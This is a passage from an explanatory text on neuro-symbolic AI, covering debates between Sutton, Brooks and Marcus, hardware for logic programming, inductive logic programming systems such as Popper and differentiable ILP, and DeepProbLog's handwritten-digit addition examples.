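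In his interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued to Sutton that a language model gives a program a sensible starting point for learning by trial and error. Sutton replied that researchers could have started with human knowledge in every earlier case too, and that in practice this had always turned out badly because they got locked into it. He expects systems that learn only from experience to overtake language models.

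AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence for Sutton's position, but nobody has yet built a system that learns from experience alone and can do what a language model does. In Sutton's own design, OaK, a program would set itself small problems, much as a baby does with toys, and build up knowledge by trying to solve them. The Tech reports that he has no large-scale examples because OaK needs networks that can keep learning reliably, and today's networks tend to forget old things as they learn new ones. He left the AI company Keen in July 2026 to work on this at his own firm, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he now thinks language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence.

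If Sutton is right that language models depend on human knowledge, their success is poor evidence that programs can do without it. It is better evidence that the knowledge doesn't have to be written as rules. People wrote the training text to explain things to other people, whereas Cyc's staff spent four decades turning knowledge into rules.

### Human design in networks

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that neural networks only move the human work elsewhere. The image networks of the time were convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights to every part of a picture. Their designers chose this because a dog is still a dog wherever it appears in the picture, and a network that had to learn this would need far more computation. People also choose the number of layers, the training procedure and the labels.

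Brooks adds that networks perform worse when useful knowledge is missing. One network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't do this, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had no built-in way to work out an object's real colour from a camera image, where colours change with the light.

Convolution has since become a good test of the disagreement. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) cut pictures into small squares and gave them to a general-purpose network designed for language, which had no convolution. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million pictures, but better after training on 300 million. Brooks was right that built-in knowledge saves data, though, as Sutton argued, the advantage disappears when there is enough data. Built-in knowledge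 is therefore still useful to anyone who has only a few thousand pictures and can't get more.

Brooks also doubts that computation will keep getting cheaper. He pointed out in 2019 that chips were improving more slowly, and that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts while a human brain needs 20. Large training runs have continued to grow, but partly because companies pay more for them. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. So cheaper computation, Sutton's first premise, no longer explains the growth by itself. Sutton seems to take the power problem seriously, as his new company aims to build a network with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts.

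### Why graphics processors suit networks better than logic

The chips that sped up neural networks did much less for logic, because they suit a different kind of computation. The neuron that priced flats multiplied each of its two inputs by a weight. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each does a million multiplications, and none depends on the result of another. Mathematicians call this matrix multiplication, and training a network consists mostly of it. A graphics processor, or GPU, originally designed for video games, has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. It handles tasks in groups, typically of 32, and all the tasks in a group carry out the same instruction at once.

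A logic program is much less regular. In the query about Susan and David, Prolog's next step depended on which unification had just failed. Suppose a GPU runs 32 such queries as a group, and half need the direct rule while the other half need the recursive rule. The GPU then has to run the two halves one after the other, so half the group is always idle. The facts that each query needs are also scattered in memory, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data.

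Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, measured the difference while running neuro-symbolic programs on a machine with a GPU:

| Measurement | Matrix multiplication | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum computing rate achieved | 96.8% | 14.7% |
| Use of the arithmetic units | 98.4% | 29.3% |
| Average share of each group doing useful work | 96.3% | 54.0% |
| Data found in the fastest cache | 88.5% | 37.0% |

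A second problem would remain even on a perfect chip, because each true-or-false statement added to a puzzle doubles the number of possible combinations. A puzzle with 30 statements has about a billion combinations, and one with 40 has about a trillion. In the worst case, a computer that is a thousand times faster can therefore handle only ten more statements in the same time. By contrast, a thousand times as much arithmetic allows a neural network layer to have about 32 times as many neurons and 32 times as many inputs. Good solvers rule out large numbers of combinations at once and rarely meet the worst case, but they can't always avoid it.

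The number of possible move sequences in chess also grows exponentially, but search succeeded there because a program can stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead. Progress is harder to estimate in a proof, since one that looks nearly finished may still be a dead end.

### The hardware lottery

Neural networks may have won because they suited a chip that happened to exist. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The usual example is the network that won ImageNet in 2012, which ran on GPUs that the games industry had paid to develop. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same thing may now be happening among types of neural network. As manufacturers design chips for the transformer, the type behind most language models, other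 types become harder to try.

Logic programming once benefited from this lottery. Hooker notes that until the mid-1990s AI students were expected to master Lisp or Prolog, which suited logical expressions but were awkward for neural networks. Japan's Fifth Generation project also spent ten years building machines specially for logic programming. The lottery therefore can't be the whole reason for Prolog's decline, which began long before anyone trained a large network on a GPU. It better explains why it was so hard for logic programming to catch up afterwards.

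Recent work shows that symbolic reasoning had missed out on much of the benefit of better hardware. *Lobster* (2025) describes a system that runs Datalog programs on GPUs and reports large speed-ups over Scallop, an engine that uses ordinary processors. Datalog suits a GPU better than Prolog does because, when it works forward from the facts, it applies the same operation to many facts in each pass and never backtracks.

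Wan and colleagues designed REASON, a chip that handles logic and probability calculations while a GPU beside it runs the neural network. Its arithmetic units form a tree, so it can quickly pass a decision to all the statements it affects, and it stops work on a branch of the search as soon as it finds a contradiction. The team compared REASON's simulated running times on six neuro-symbolic programs with times measured on real GPUs. REASON was about 51 times as fast as the Orin NX, a small processor for robots, and 12 times as fast as the RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. It was 1.6 times as fast as the A100, a data-centre GPU, but used 1/268 as much energy.

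Wan and colleagues describe the two larger figures as speed-ups of the whole task, which is hard to reconcile with their own measurements. On the A6000, AlphaGeometry, a geometry program from Google, spent 64% of its running time on symbolic work and 36% on the neural network. If a task takes 100 seconds and a new chip reduces the symbolic part to nothing, the network still takes 36 seconds, so the task runs at most 2.8 times as fast. A twelvefold gain would require the neural part to become much faster too, unless the figure describes only the symbolic reasoning.

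Even a real twelvefold speedup would let a worst-case search handle only three or four more true-or-false statements. It could still make a robot respond in one second instead of twelve, the kind of use the designers have in mind. But a faster chip doesn't reduce the work of writing the rules.

### Symbols that nobody put there

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that many networks develop something very like symbols as they learn, whereas the argument above assumes that networks trained on data have no symbols.

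A neural network represents everything as vectors, which are lists of numbers. If it represented a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. One solution, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1987, is to multiply each word by a vector for its role in the sentence before adding. In a toy version that ignores the verb, let cats be 2 and dogs be 5, and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Then "cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 5) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (5, 2).

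- cats chase dogs: 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (2, 5)
- dogs chase cats: 5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (5, 2)

The two sentences now have different vectors, and anyone who knows the roles can read off which animal is doing the chasing. A Prolog fact such as `chases(cats, dogs)` also marks each role by its position. In the full version the words are long vectors too, and the equation is

encoding = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

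Here f is the vector of a word or other item, r is the vector of its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in f by every number in r. W stretches and rotates the result, and b shifts it, to match how the network arranges its numbers.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether trained networks represent their inputs in this way without being designed to. They chose which roles to look for, then trained f, r, W and b to bring the equation's output as close as possible to the network's vectors. Next, they replaced the network's vectors with the equation's output and used the rest of the network to complete the task.

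They began with small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters. The networks still reversed at least 99.98% of new lists correctly when the replacement used roles that gave each letter's position from both ends of the list. The replacement failed when all the letters shared a single role, which discards their order, so an equation of this form doesn't fit automatically.

The team then tested language models, studying GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in the most detail. It did six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar, such as working out 7 + −6 × 3 or turning a sentence into the passive. The team replaced the vectors for the varying part of the question in every layer. Accuracy hardly changed, and the largest drop, in arithmetic, was 2.36 percentage points.

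The team also edited the vectors to test whether the model used this structure. For the problem −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the equation's vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position". The model should then answer −34 instead of −14, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In another test, they moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, and the model behaved as if it had read about polite economists instead of polite tourists. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

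McCoy and colleagues checked whether the equation had memorised a separate vector for every combination of word and role by leaving some combinations out when they fitted it. For example, "scientist" might appear only as an object in the fitting data, and the equation would then have to represent it as a subject. The equation did far better than memorisation would allow in nearly all the networks and tasks, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS.

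These results are about how a network represents a question. The equation gives a structured description of 7 + −6 × 3, but the study doesn't explain how the network then gets −11. People also had to supply the list of roles, which was feasible because the tasks were simple and the sentences came from a fixed grammar. Nobody has supplied such a list for an ordinary conversation.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are almost, but not quite, symbol systems. In one experiment that supports this, they trained a separate network to reconstruct complicated sentences from the single vector that GPT-OSS produces for the full stop at the end of each one. It got 71% of sentences exactly right from the model's real vectors, but 96% from the tidied-up versions produced by the equation. The real vectors seem to contain a blurred form of the same structure. The blur may just be noise, or it may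 help with parts of language that don't divide neatly into symbols.

### Whether symbols have to be built in

Gary Marcus, who wrote the 2023 defence of Cyc with Lenat, has argued since the 1990s that networks need built-in symbols. His central point is that a rule with variables applies to new cases, while a network learns from particular examples and may fail on new ones. The ancestor rule, for instance, works for any X and Y, including people nobody had heard of when the programmer wrote it. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment that supports him, in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. Their explanation is that a network may develop symbol-like structure only for combinations that appear in its training data.

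Marcus often uses multiplication as an example. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discusses a language model trained on 50 million arithmetic records that still got many long multiplications wrong. He writes that the product of 47,323 and 19,223 is always 909,690,029, and that an answer that is only close is wrong. A schoolbook procedure gets it right every time. Marcus concludes that language models don't truly understand multiplication, however much data they train on.

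This was a poor forecast of what language models would be able to do in mathematics. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers had checked some of the proofs. It is harder to settle whether the models "truly understand" multiplication, because Marcus doesn't name a test for understanding.

Marcus has since relied more on a different argument. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he points out that leading models do better when they can write and run computer programs, and that programs are made of symbols. For example, a model can now use Python to multiply numbers exactly. This is a good argument for giving networks symbolic tools, but a much weaker one for building symbols into the network itself, since the model learned from data how to write the program.

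Nicky Case and Nora Danger defend explicit symbols with an experiment in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026). Their program, AlexNot, has no neural network. It attempts ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to another grid. AlexNot searches for a short program that accounts for the examples, using hand-made pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, and people can read its reasoning. Combined with the neural program that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's hidden puzzles.

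The contest limits how much computing power an entry can use, which keeps out the largest commercial models. Those models do far better on ARC-AGI-2. Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, although at a vastly higher cost per puzzle. Case and Danger argue for symbols mainly because of price and because the reasoning can be checked, but they don't want AI to go back to purely symbolic programs.

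## Programs that learn rules from examples

AlexNot's designers wrote its pattern detectors by hand, but the program finds the rule for each puzzle itself. Similarly, in inductive logic programming, or ILP, people supply facts and examples, and a program searches for logical rules that explain them. The idea is about as old as Prolog. Gordon Plotkin worked out much of the theory in a 1971 thesis at Edinburgh, and Stephen Muggleton named the field in 1991. Its appeal is that it could produce readable rules without people having to get them from experts one at a time.

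### Learning what a grandparent is

An ILP program needs background facts, positive examples, negative examples and a description of the rules it may build. Here is a small task that uses the family from the earlier program:

```
Background facts
parent(susan, mary).      parent(susan, john).
parent(mary, michael).    parent(john, david).
female(susan).            female(mary).

Positive examples
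grandparent(susan, michael).
grandparent(susan, david).

Negative examples
grandparent(susan, mary).
grandparent(mary, david).
```

The description of permitted rules is called the language bias. In this task it might require the conclusion to be `grandparent(X, Y)`, allow the conditions to use `parent` and `female`, and limit each rule to three variables. The output is a set of rules that, together with the background facts, implies every positive example and no negative one.

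One candidate is

```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z).
```

This makes anyone with a child a grandparent of everybody. It covers both positive examples, but also both negative ones, so it is too general. Another candidate is

```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y), female(Z).
```

This rule covers only grandparents on the mother's side. It includes Susan and Michael but not Susan and David, who are related through John, so it is too specific. Without the last condition, the rule covers both positive examples and neither negative one, and it matches what people mean by a grandparent.

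Four examples were enough here, whereas a neural network usually needs far more, but the choice of examples mattered. Without David, the rule about mothers would also fit all the examples, and the program would have to choose between the two rules by something else, such as their length.

### Counting the possible rules

The program has to find this rule among all those the language bias permits. With three variables, `parent` alone gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible conditions, from `parent(X, X)` to `parent(Z, Z)`. There are 36 ways to choose two of them, and one of these pairs forms the grandparent rule.

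A computer can try 36 rules in an instant. But with ten two-place predicates instead of one, there are 90 possible conditions, 4,005 pairs and 117,480 sets of three. Some definitions, such as "ancestor", also need more than one rule, and there are about eight million ways to choose two rules with two conditions each.

Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, count the possible rules for a task with eight predicates about lists and numbers. There are at least 3,183,545, even when the rules must be short and use at most four variables. Any set of these rules is a possible program, so the number of possible programs has nearly a million digits.

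### How Popper learns from wrong rules

*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) describes Popper, an ILP system that uses each wrong answer to rule out others. The system is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses.

In one example, Popper has to learn how to find the last letter of a word. The positive examples are that "laura" ends in a and "penelope" ends in e. The negative examples are that "emma" does not end in m and "james" does not end in e. The background program can take the first letter of a word, remove the first letter, or reverse the word. For simplicity, there are only eight candidate programs.

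1. Popper generates a short candidate, which says that the last letter is the first letter.
2. It tests this on the examples. The candidate is wrong for both "laura" and "penelope", so it is too specific.
3. Adding conditions to a rule can only make it cover fewer cases. Popper therefore adds a constraint that removes the two candidates that consist of this rule with extra conditions.
4. The next candidate says that the last letter is the second letter. This happens to be right for "laura" and "penelope", but it also gives m for "emma", so it is too general.
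5. Adding another rule to a program can only make it cover more cases. Popper removes the two candidates that contain the second-letter rule alongside another rule.
6. The third candidate reverses the word and takes the first letter. It fits all four examples, and Popper stops.

Popper tested three candidates and eliminated four others without testing them. The number of tests it can skip grows with the number of possible rules. In the grandparent task, the rule whose only condition is `parent(X, Y)` covers neither positive example, so longer rules that include this condition can't cover either one. With ten predicates, testing this rule eliminates 89 of the 4,005 pairs of conditions and 3,916 of the 117,480 sets of three.

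Popper uses both main branches of logic programming. An answer set solver generates candidate programs, and Prolog runs each one on the examples. Each failure adds a line to the solver's program, like the line that stopped neighbouring regions on the map from sharing a colour. Later versions also save any program that covers some of the positive examples and none of the negative ones, then look for the smallest combination of these programs that covers all the positive examples.

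### FOIL, Progol and the trouble with recursion

Older systems learn one rule at a time. They find a rule that covers some of the positive examples, set those examples aside, and look for another rule to cover the rest.

FOIL, which Ross Quinlan published in 1990, starts with a rule that has no conditions and repeatedly adds the condition that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones. This is fast, but a condition may be useful only in combination with another. In the grandparent task, `parent(X, Z)` on its own covers all four examples, so it seems almost useless, although the correct rule includes it.

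Muggleton's Progol, from 1995, starts from a single positive example and collects everything the background facts say about the people connected with it. For Susan and Michael, this gives

```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y), parent(X, W),
                     parent(W, V), female(X), female(Z).
```

This is called the bottom clause. Progol looks for a shorter rule that keeps only some of its conditions. Six conditions give only 64 possible selections, and one of them is the right rule. But with more background facts, the bottom clause can become very long, and Progol may have to build a new one for every positive example.

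Both systems have trouble with recursive rules. Suppose Progol is learning "ancestor" and tests the recursive rule from the family program. To check it for Susan and David, Progol needs the fact that Susan's son John is David's ancestor. If that fact isn't among the examples and Progol hasn't yet learned the direct rule, the recursive rule appears to explain nothing. Popper avoids this problem by testing the two rules together as one program.

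### Larger tasks

Much recent work tries to stop Popper from considering rules that can't be useful. For example, a program can write the same rule many times with different variable names. If eight variables appear only in the conditions, there are up to 40,320 ways to name them. Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2025), in *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming*, added constraints that remove many of these duplicates. They tested the method on a classic puzzle about what distinguishes eastbound trains from westbound ones, and measured how long Popper spent generating candidates:

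| Variables allowed in a rule | Without the constraints | With the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 125 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 8 | 1,411 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 9 | stopped after an hour | 17 seconds |

Most tasks benefited much less. The constraints clearly reduced this time on 97 of 449 tasks and made no significant difference on nearly all the others.

Shrinker, which Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna built, searches for pointless rules before Popper processes any examples. In the family program, nobody is their own parent, and no two people are each other's parents. These two facts reduce the 36 pairs of `parent` conditions to 12. On 419 tasks, ten seconds of this preparation reduced the learning time on 178 and increased it on 18, usually by about a second. The time fell from six and a half hours to one second on a task that involved working out the rules of a board game from records of play,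 and from ten hours to 33 seconds on another task.

Shrinker relies on the closed-world assumption, so gaps in the background facts can cause errors. The family program records only one parent for each child. Shrinker would infer that nobody has two and discard any rule about a child's two parents. Losing that rule does no harm in this family, but another family might need it.

### Mistakes in the examples

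A program that has to fit every example can't ignore a wrong one. Suppose somebody mistakenly enters Mary, who is David's aunt, as his grandparent. No short rule then fits all the examples, and the first version of Popper had no way to treat the entry as an error. But *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) notes that most ILP systems, including the older FOIL and Progol, can learn from examples with errors in them.

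A later version of Popper, MaxSynth, can too. According to *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025), it looks for the program with the lowest value of

program size + false positives + false negatives

The size is the number of conclusions and conditions in the program. The grandparent rule has a size of 3 and makes one error, on the entry about Mary, so its total is 4. Adding a second rule that made aunts grandparents would require a conclusion and three conditions, raising the total to at least 7. MaxSynth therefore keeps the simple rule despite its error. The second rule would be worth adding only if at least five aunts were listed as grandparents.

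The same calculation makes MaxSynth ignore rare exceptions that are real. If only one bird in the examples is a penguin, misclassifying it adds less to the total that MaxSynth minimizes than a rule for penguins would.

### Giving each candidate rule a weight

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) describes a different approach, called differentiable ILP. The system generates all the candidate rules at the start, gives them weights, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, as in a neural network.

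Suppose there are just two candidate rules for "grandparent", the right one and a wrong one under which every parent is a grandparent. Both weights start at 0, and the system converts them into probabilities of 0.5 each. Only the right rule implies that Susan is David's grandparent, so the system gives that statement a probability of 0.5. The statement is labelled true in the training example. With a step size of 0.5, one training step changes the right rule's weight to 0.25 and the wrong rule's to −0.25, which raises the probability of the right rule to 0.62. After enough steps, that probability is close to 1, and people can read the learned rule.

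The facts can be uncertain too. If the system gives a probability of 0.9 that Susan is John's parent and 0.8 that John is David's, the grandparent rule gives a value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the conclusion that Susan is David's grandparent. The system works forward from the facts, like Datalog, and combines a conclusion's existing value x with a new value y using x + y − xy, the formula that MYCIN used for certainty factors.

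Evans and Grefenstette tried this on 20 small tasks, training the system 200 times on each with different random starting weights. It learned "grandparent" in 96.5% of the runs and "uncle" in 70%. It learned divisibility by three in only 10%, but the successful runs produced a rule that works for numbers of any size from examples that covered only 0 to 6. Users can reduce the effect of failed runs by repeating the training and keeping the run that best fits the examples.

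The system also tolerated wrong labels. When the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the examples, the error on new cases stayed at zero in four of six tasks and was 0.005 and 0.065 in the other two. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.25. With 20% swapped, every task had some error, up to 0.171. Some older systems also tolerated errors, although Evans and Grefenstette present this as something traditional ILP could not do.

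The system's ability to learn from pictures was a clearer gain. The researchers connected it to a neural network that could already recognise handwritten digits, then trained the system to say whether the left digit of a pair was smaller than the right one, leaving some pairs of numbers out of the training. An ordinary neural network that had seen 2 with 3 and 3 with 4, but never 2 with 4, could not work out the missing case. The rule-learning system still did well when 70% of the pairs were missing.

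The system's main drawback was its memory use. For a task of the same form as "ancestor", it generates 8 candidates for the first rule and 58 for the second, and gives a weight to each of the 464 pairs. For every pair, it also has to store what the two rules imply about every possible combination of people. By the paper's formula, a family of four needs about 276,000 numbers and a family of 100 needs about 2.8 billion, or 11 gigabytes. Ten times as many people need roughly a thousand times as much memory. A version with one weight per rule needed less memory but got stuck on harder tasks.

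Evans and Grefenstette therefore limited their system to predicates with at most two arguments and did not test it on larger datasets such as IMDB, a collection of facts about films. Recent tests of Popper include IMDB.

Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) report in *ANDRE* that their system finds the right rules more reliably than earlier differentiable systems when a moderate share of the labels is wrong. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) trains a neural network and pushes its weights towards −1, 0 or 1, so that each neuron becomes a logical operation. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0 computes "and".

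On MONK-3, a standard test with cartoon robots, Leandro's network produced a short formula about body shape and jacket colour that was right for 97.2% of the 432 possible robots. The formula gets the other 12 wrong because the network, like MaxSynth, found the main rule but left out an exception. The true rule also accepts robots with a green jacket and a sword, whatever their body shape.

### Searching for programs in AlexNot

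The same kind of search works for programs that aren't logical rules. Popper's test tasks include simplified ARC puzzles with a single row of squares, and AlexNot works on the full grids of ARC-AGI-2. It uses evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes candidate programs and keeps those that best compress the examples. AlexNot, like MaxSynth, therefore balances a program's length against its errors.

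Case and Danger report that AlexNot needs about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. On the contest's computers, it finishes all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, which leaves most of the permitted time for a neural program. AlexNot scored 13.33% alone and 31.53% with that program, but on different puzzles, so the gap doesn't measure how much the neural program added.

The hand-made detectors helped AlexNot a good deal. The puzzles use only ideas that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting and whether two things are the same. The detectors cover ideas of this kind, so the program didn't have to discover them.

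### Who chooses the predicates

ILP systems get similar help. The grandparent task was easy partly because somebody had already thought of `parent`. If the background facts used only `mother` and `father`, defining grandparent directly would take four rules, one for each combination, with a total size of 12. Defining `parent` first, with one rule for mothers and one for fathers, and then using it in the grandparent rule reduces the total size to 7.

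Making up a useful predicate in this way is called predicate invention, and some systems can do it. The differentiable system invented "two greater than" to define even numbers, though people had specified how many new predicates to create and how many arguments each should take. The first version of Popper couldn't invent predicates.

Giving the program every predicate that might be useful does not work, because the number of possible rules then grows too fast. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes this problem when using Popper to learn rules for robot tasks. The user has to choose the predicates, limit the form of the rules and divide each task into smaller concepts, which Popper learns in order so that it can use earlier concepts to build later ones. Evans and Grefenstette call the need for hand-made rule templates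 "the key weakness in existing ILP systems", including their own. They tried to avoid this need by running every possible template in turn on a large cluster of computers, which took an enormous amount of computation.

ILP therefore removes only part of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Given enough past orders, a program might have learned XCON's rule about multiplexers and panel space, but only if somebody had realised that panel space mattered and recorded it for each order. Researchers have begun using language models to identify which properties matter, and *ADVENT* (2026) uses one to invent predicates.

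The predicates also have to be connected to observations of the world. In the robot study, the researchers assumed they already had a procedure for turning each demonstration into facts, such as which block is on top of which. With camera images, that procedure would usually be a neural network.

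## Neural networks inside logic programs

When the inputs are camera images, a person can write the rules and use a neural network to recognise the things they mention. The two are hard to combine because a Prolog fact is either in the program or not, while a network supplies only probabilities. Training also needs a gradient, which yes-or-no answers don't provide. Suppose a program takes the most likely digit in each of two photographs and adds them. A tiny change to one of the network's weights rarely changes the most likely digit, so the sum stays the same and the training procedure has no information about which way to move the weight. Allowing facts in the program to have probabilities solves both problems.

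### Facts with probabilities

*Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming* (2024) credits Poole (1993) and Sato (1995) with the first frameworks for probabilistic logic programming. Sato's version, the distribution semantics, treats each uncertain fact as an independent toss of a biased coin. Each combination of outcomes gives an ordinary logic program, called a possible world. The probability of a statement is the total probability of the worlds in which it is provable.

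ProbLog, a language from 2007, adds such facts to Prolog. Here is a small alarm program:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
0.5::hears_alarm(mary).

alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X).
```

Three uncertain facts make eight possible worlds, and Mary calls in three of them:

- earthquake, no burglary, Mary hears the alarm: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09
- burglary, no earthquake, Mary hears the alarm: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04
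- both, and Mary hears the alarm: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01

The probability that Mary calls is therefore 0.14. The program also handles the case that certainty factors could not. If the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.28, or about 0.36. If an earthquake is then confirmed, the probability falls back to 0.1, even though the program has no rule for that adjustment.

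### Adding two handwritten digits

In ProbLog a person types in the probabilities. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, let a neural network supply them instead. Their standard example has two statements, shown here with longer variable names:

```
nn(m_digit, [Image], D, [0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9]) :: digit(Image, D).
addition(Image1, Image2, Sum) :-
    digit(Image1, D1), digit(Image2, D2), Sum is D1 + D2.
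```

The first declares `digit` as a neural predicate, so the network `m_digit` gives a probability to each of the ten statements from `digit(Image, 0)` to `digit(Image, 9)`. The second is an ordinary Prolog rule for addition.

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 2 and 0.3 of being a 3. For the second image it gives 0.4 for a 2 and 0.6 for a 3. All other digits have a probability of zero. There are four possible worlds:

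| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 6 |

Two worlds give a sum of 5, so its probability is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54.

### How a label on the sum trains the digit recogniser

Suppose a training example consists of these two images and the label 5, which is the sum of the digits, with no labels for the individual digits. The error, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the program gives to the correct sum, here −ln 0.54 = 0.62. It would be zero if the program gave 5 a probability of 1.

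Write a₂ and a₃ for the first image's probabilities and b₂ and b₃ for the second's. The probability of the label is

P = a₂b₃ + a₃b₂

The rate of change of P with respect to a₂ is b₃, or 0.6, and with respect to a₃ it is b₂, or 0.4. Dividing by P and changing the sign gives the gradient of the loss, which is −1.11 for a₂ and −0.74 for a₃. Raising either probability would reduce the loss, but they have to add up to 1, so training can't raise both. Raising a₂ and lowering a₃ by the same small amount reduces the loss, because a₂ has the larger effect.

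The network enforces the total of 1 by computing a score for each digit and converting the scores into probabilities. Carrying the gradient back through that conversion gives a simple result for each score:

gradient = current probability − probability once the sum is known

The world with a 2 followed by a 3 contributes 0.42 of the 0.54 probability of the sum 5, so once the sum is known, that world has a probability of 0.42 / 0.54 = 0.78. The gradient is 0.70 − 0.78 = −0.08 for "the first digit is a 2" and 0.60 − 0.78 = −0.18 for "the second digit is a 3". The second image gets the larger correction because the network gave the 3 a lower probability than the 2. If the procedure changed the scores directly, one step with a step size of 1 would raise the two probabilities to 0.73 and 0.68, and the probability of the sum 5 to 0.58. In practice, backpropagation passes both corrections on to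 the same weights, because one network reads both images.

A single sum can't distinguish a 2 and a 3 from a 1 and a 4, but the network can learn to tell the digits apart from all the labels together. A pair labelled 0 must be two zeros. Once the network recognises zeros, it can learn what a one looks like from pairs labelled 1, and so on up to 9. In some tasks, the labels don't determine what each symbol means, and a network can fit them all with the wrong meanings.

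The same procedure can train probabilities in the logic program along with the network. Manhaeve and colleagues describe a game in which a player tosses two coins and draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or either coin shows heads. Each training example contains only photographs of the coins and whether the player won. Suppose the network gives heads a probability of 0.9 on the first coin and 0.2 on the second, and the program's probability of a red ball is 0.5. The player then loses with probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 and wins with probability 0.96. The gradient of the probability of winning is 0.4 for the first coin, 0.05 for the second and 0.08 for the ball, so one label adjusts both the network and the estimated probability of drawing a red ball.

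### Early results on digits

In a longer article, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, compared this short program with an ordinary network that took both images and chose among the 19 possible sums. These were the percentages of new sums that each got right:

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
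| 3,000 | 92.2 | 78.3 |
| 300 | 67.2 | 23.6 |

With 300 pairs, DeepProbLog's result had a standard deviation of 25 points across runs. The gap between DeepProbLog and the ordinary network was wider for sums of two-digit numbers: after 1,500 examples, DeepProbLog got 87.2% right and the ordinary network 1.3%. A digit recogniser trained only on single-digit sums got 93.4% of the two-digit sums right without further training, since only the logic program had to change.

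DeepProbLog also learned despite wrong labels. The researchers replaced 80% of the labels with random sums and added a line to the program to allow for an unknown share of random labels. The program still got 73.2% of new sums right, compared with 8.8% for the ordinary network, and estimated that 80.3% of the labels were random.

These results show how much a correct rule helps when examples are scarce. They don't show that DeepProbLog learns better, because a person wrote the rule for addition into its program, while the ordinary network had to learn addition from the examples. Today a general-purpose model can read two handwritten digits and add them without such a program, so the results matter mainly for tasks with little data and a known rule.

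A neural predicate can also stand for a decision. In another experiment the researchers wrote a sorting program but left out the test of whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. A small network learned that test from examples of lists before and after sorting. After training on lists of at most six numbers, the program sorted lists of 64 without a mistake. An earlier system for filling such gaps, which didn't use logic, also sorted lists of 64 correctly after training on lists of two or three numbers, but it failed when trained on lists of four.

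### A rule as a definition and as a constraint

In the addition program, the rule computes the sum, so the network never predicts it. In *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025) call this using a rule as a definition, and distinguish it from using a rule as a constraint on things a network predicts separately.

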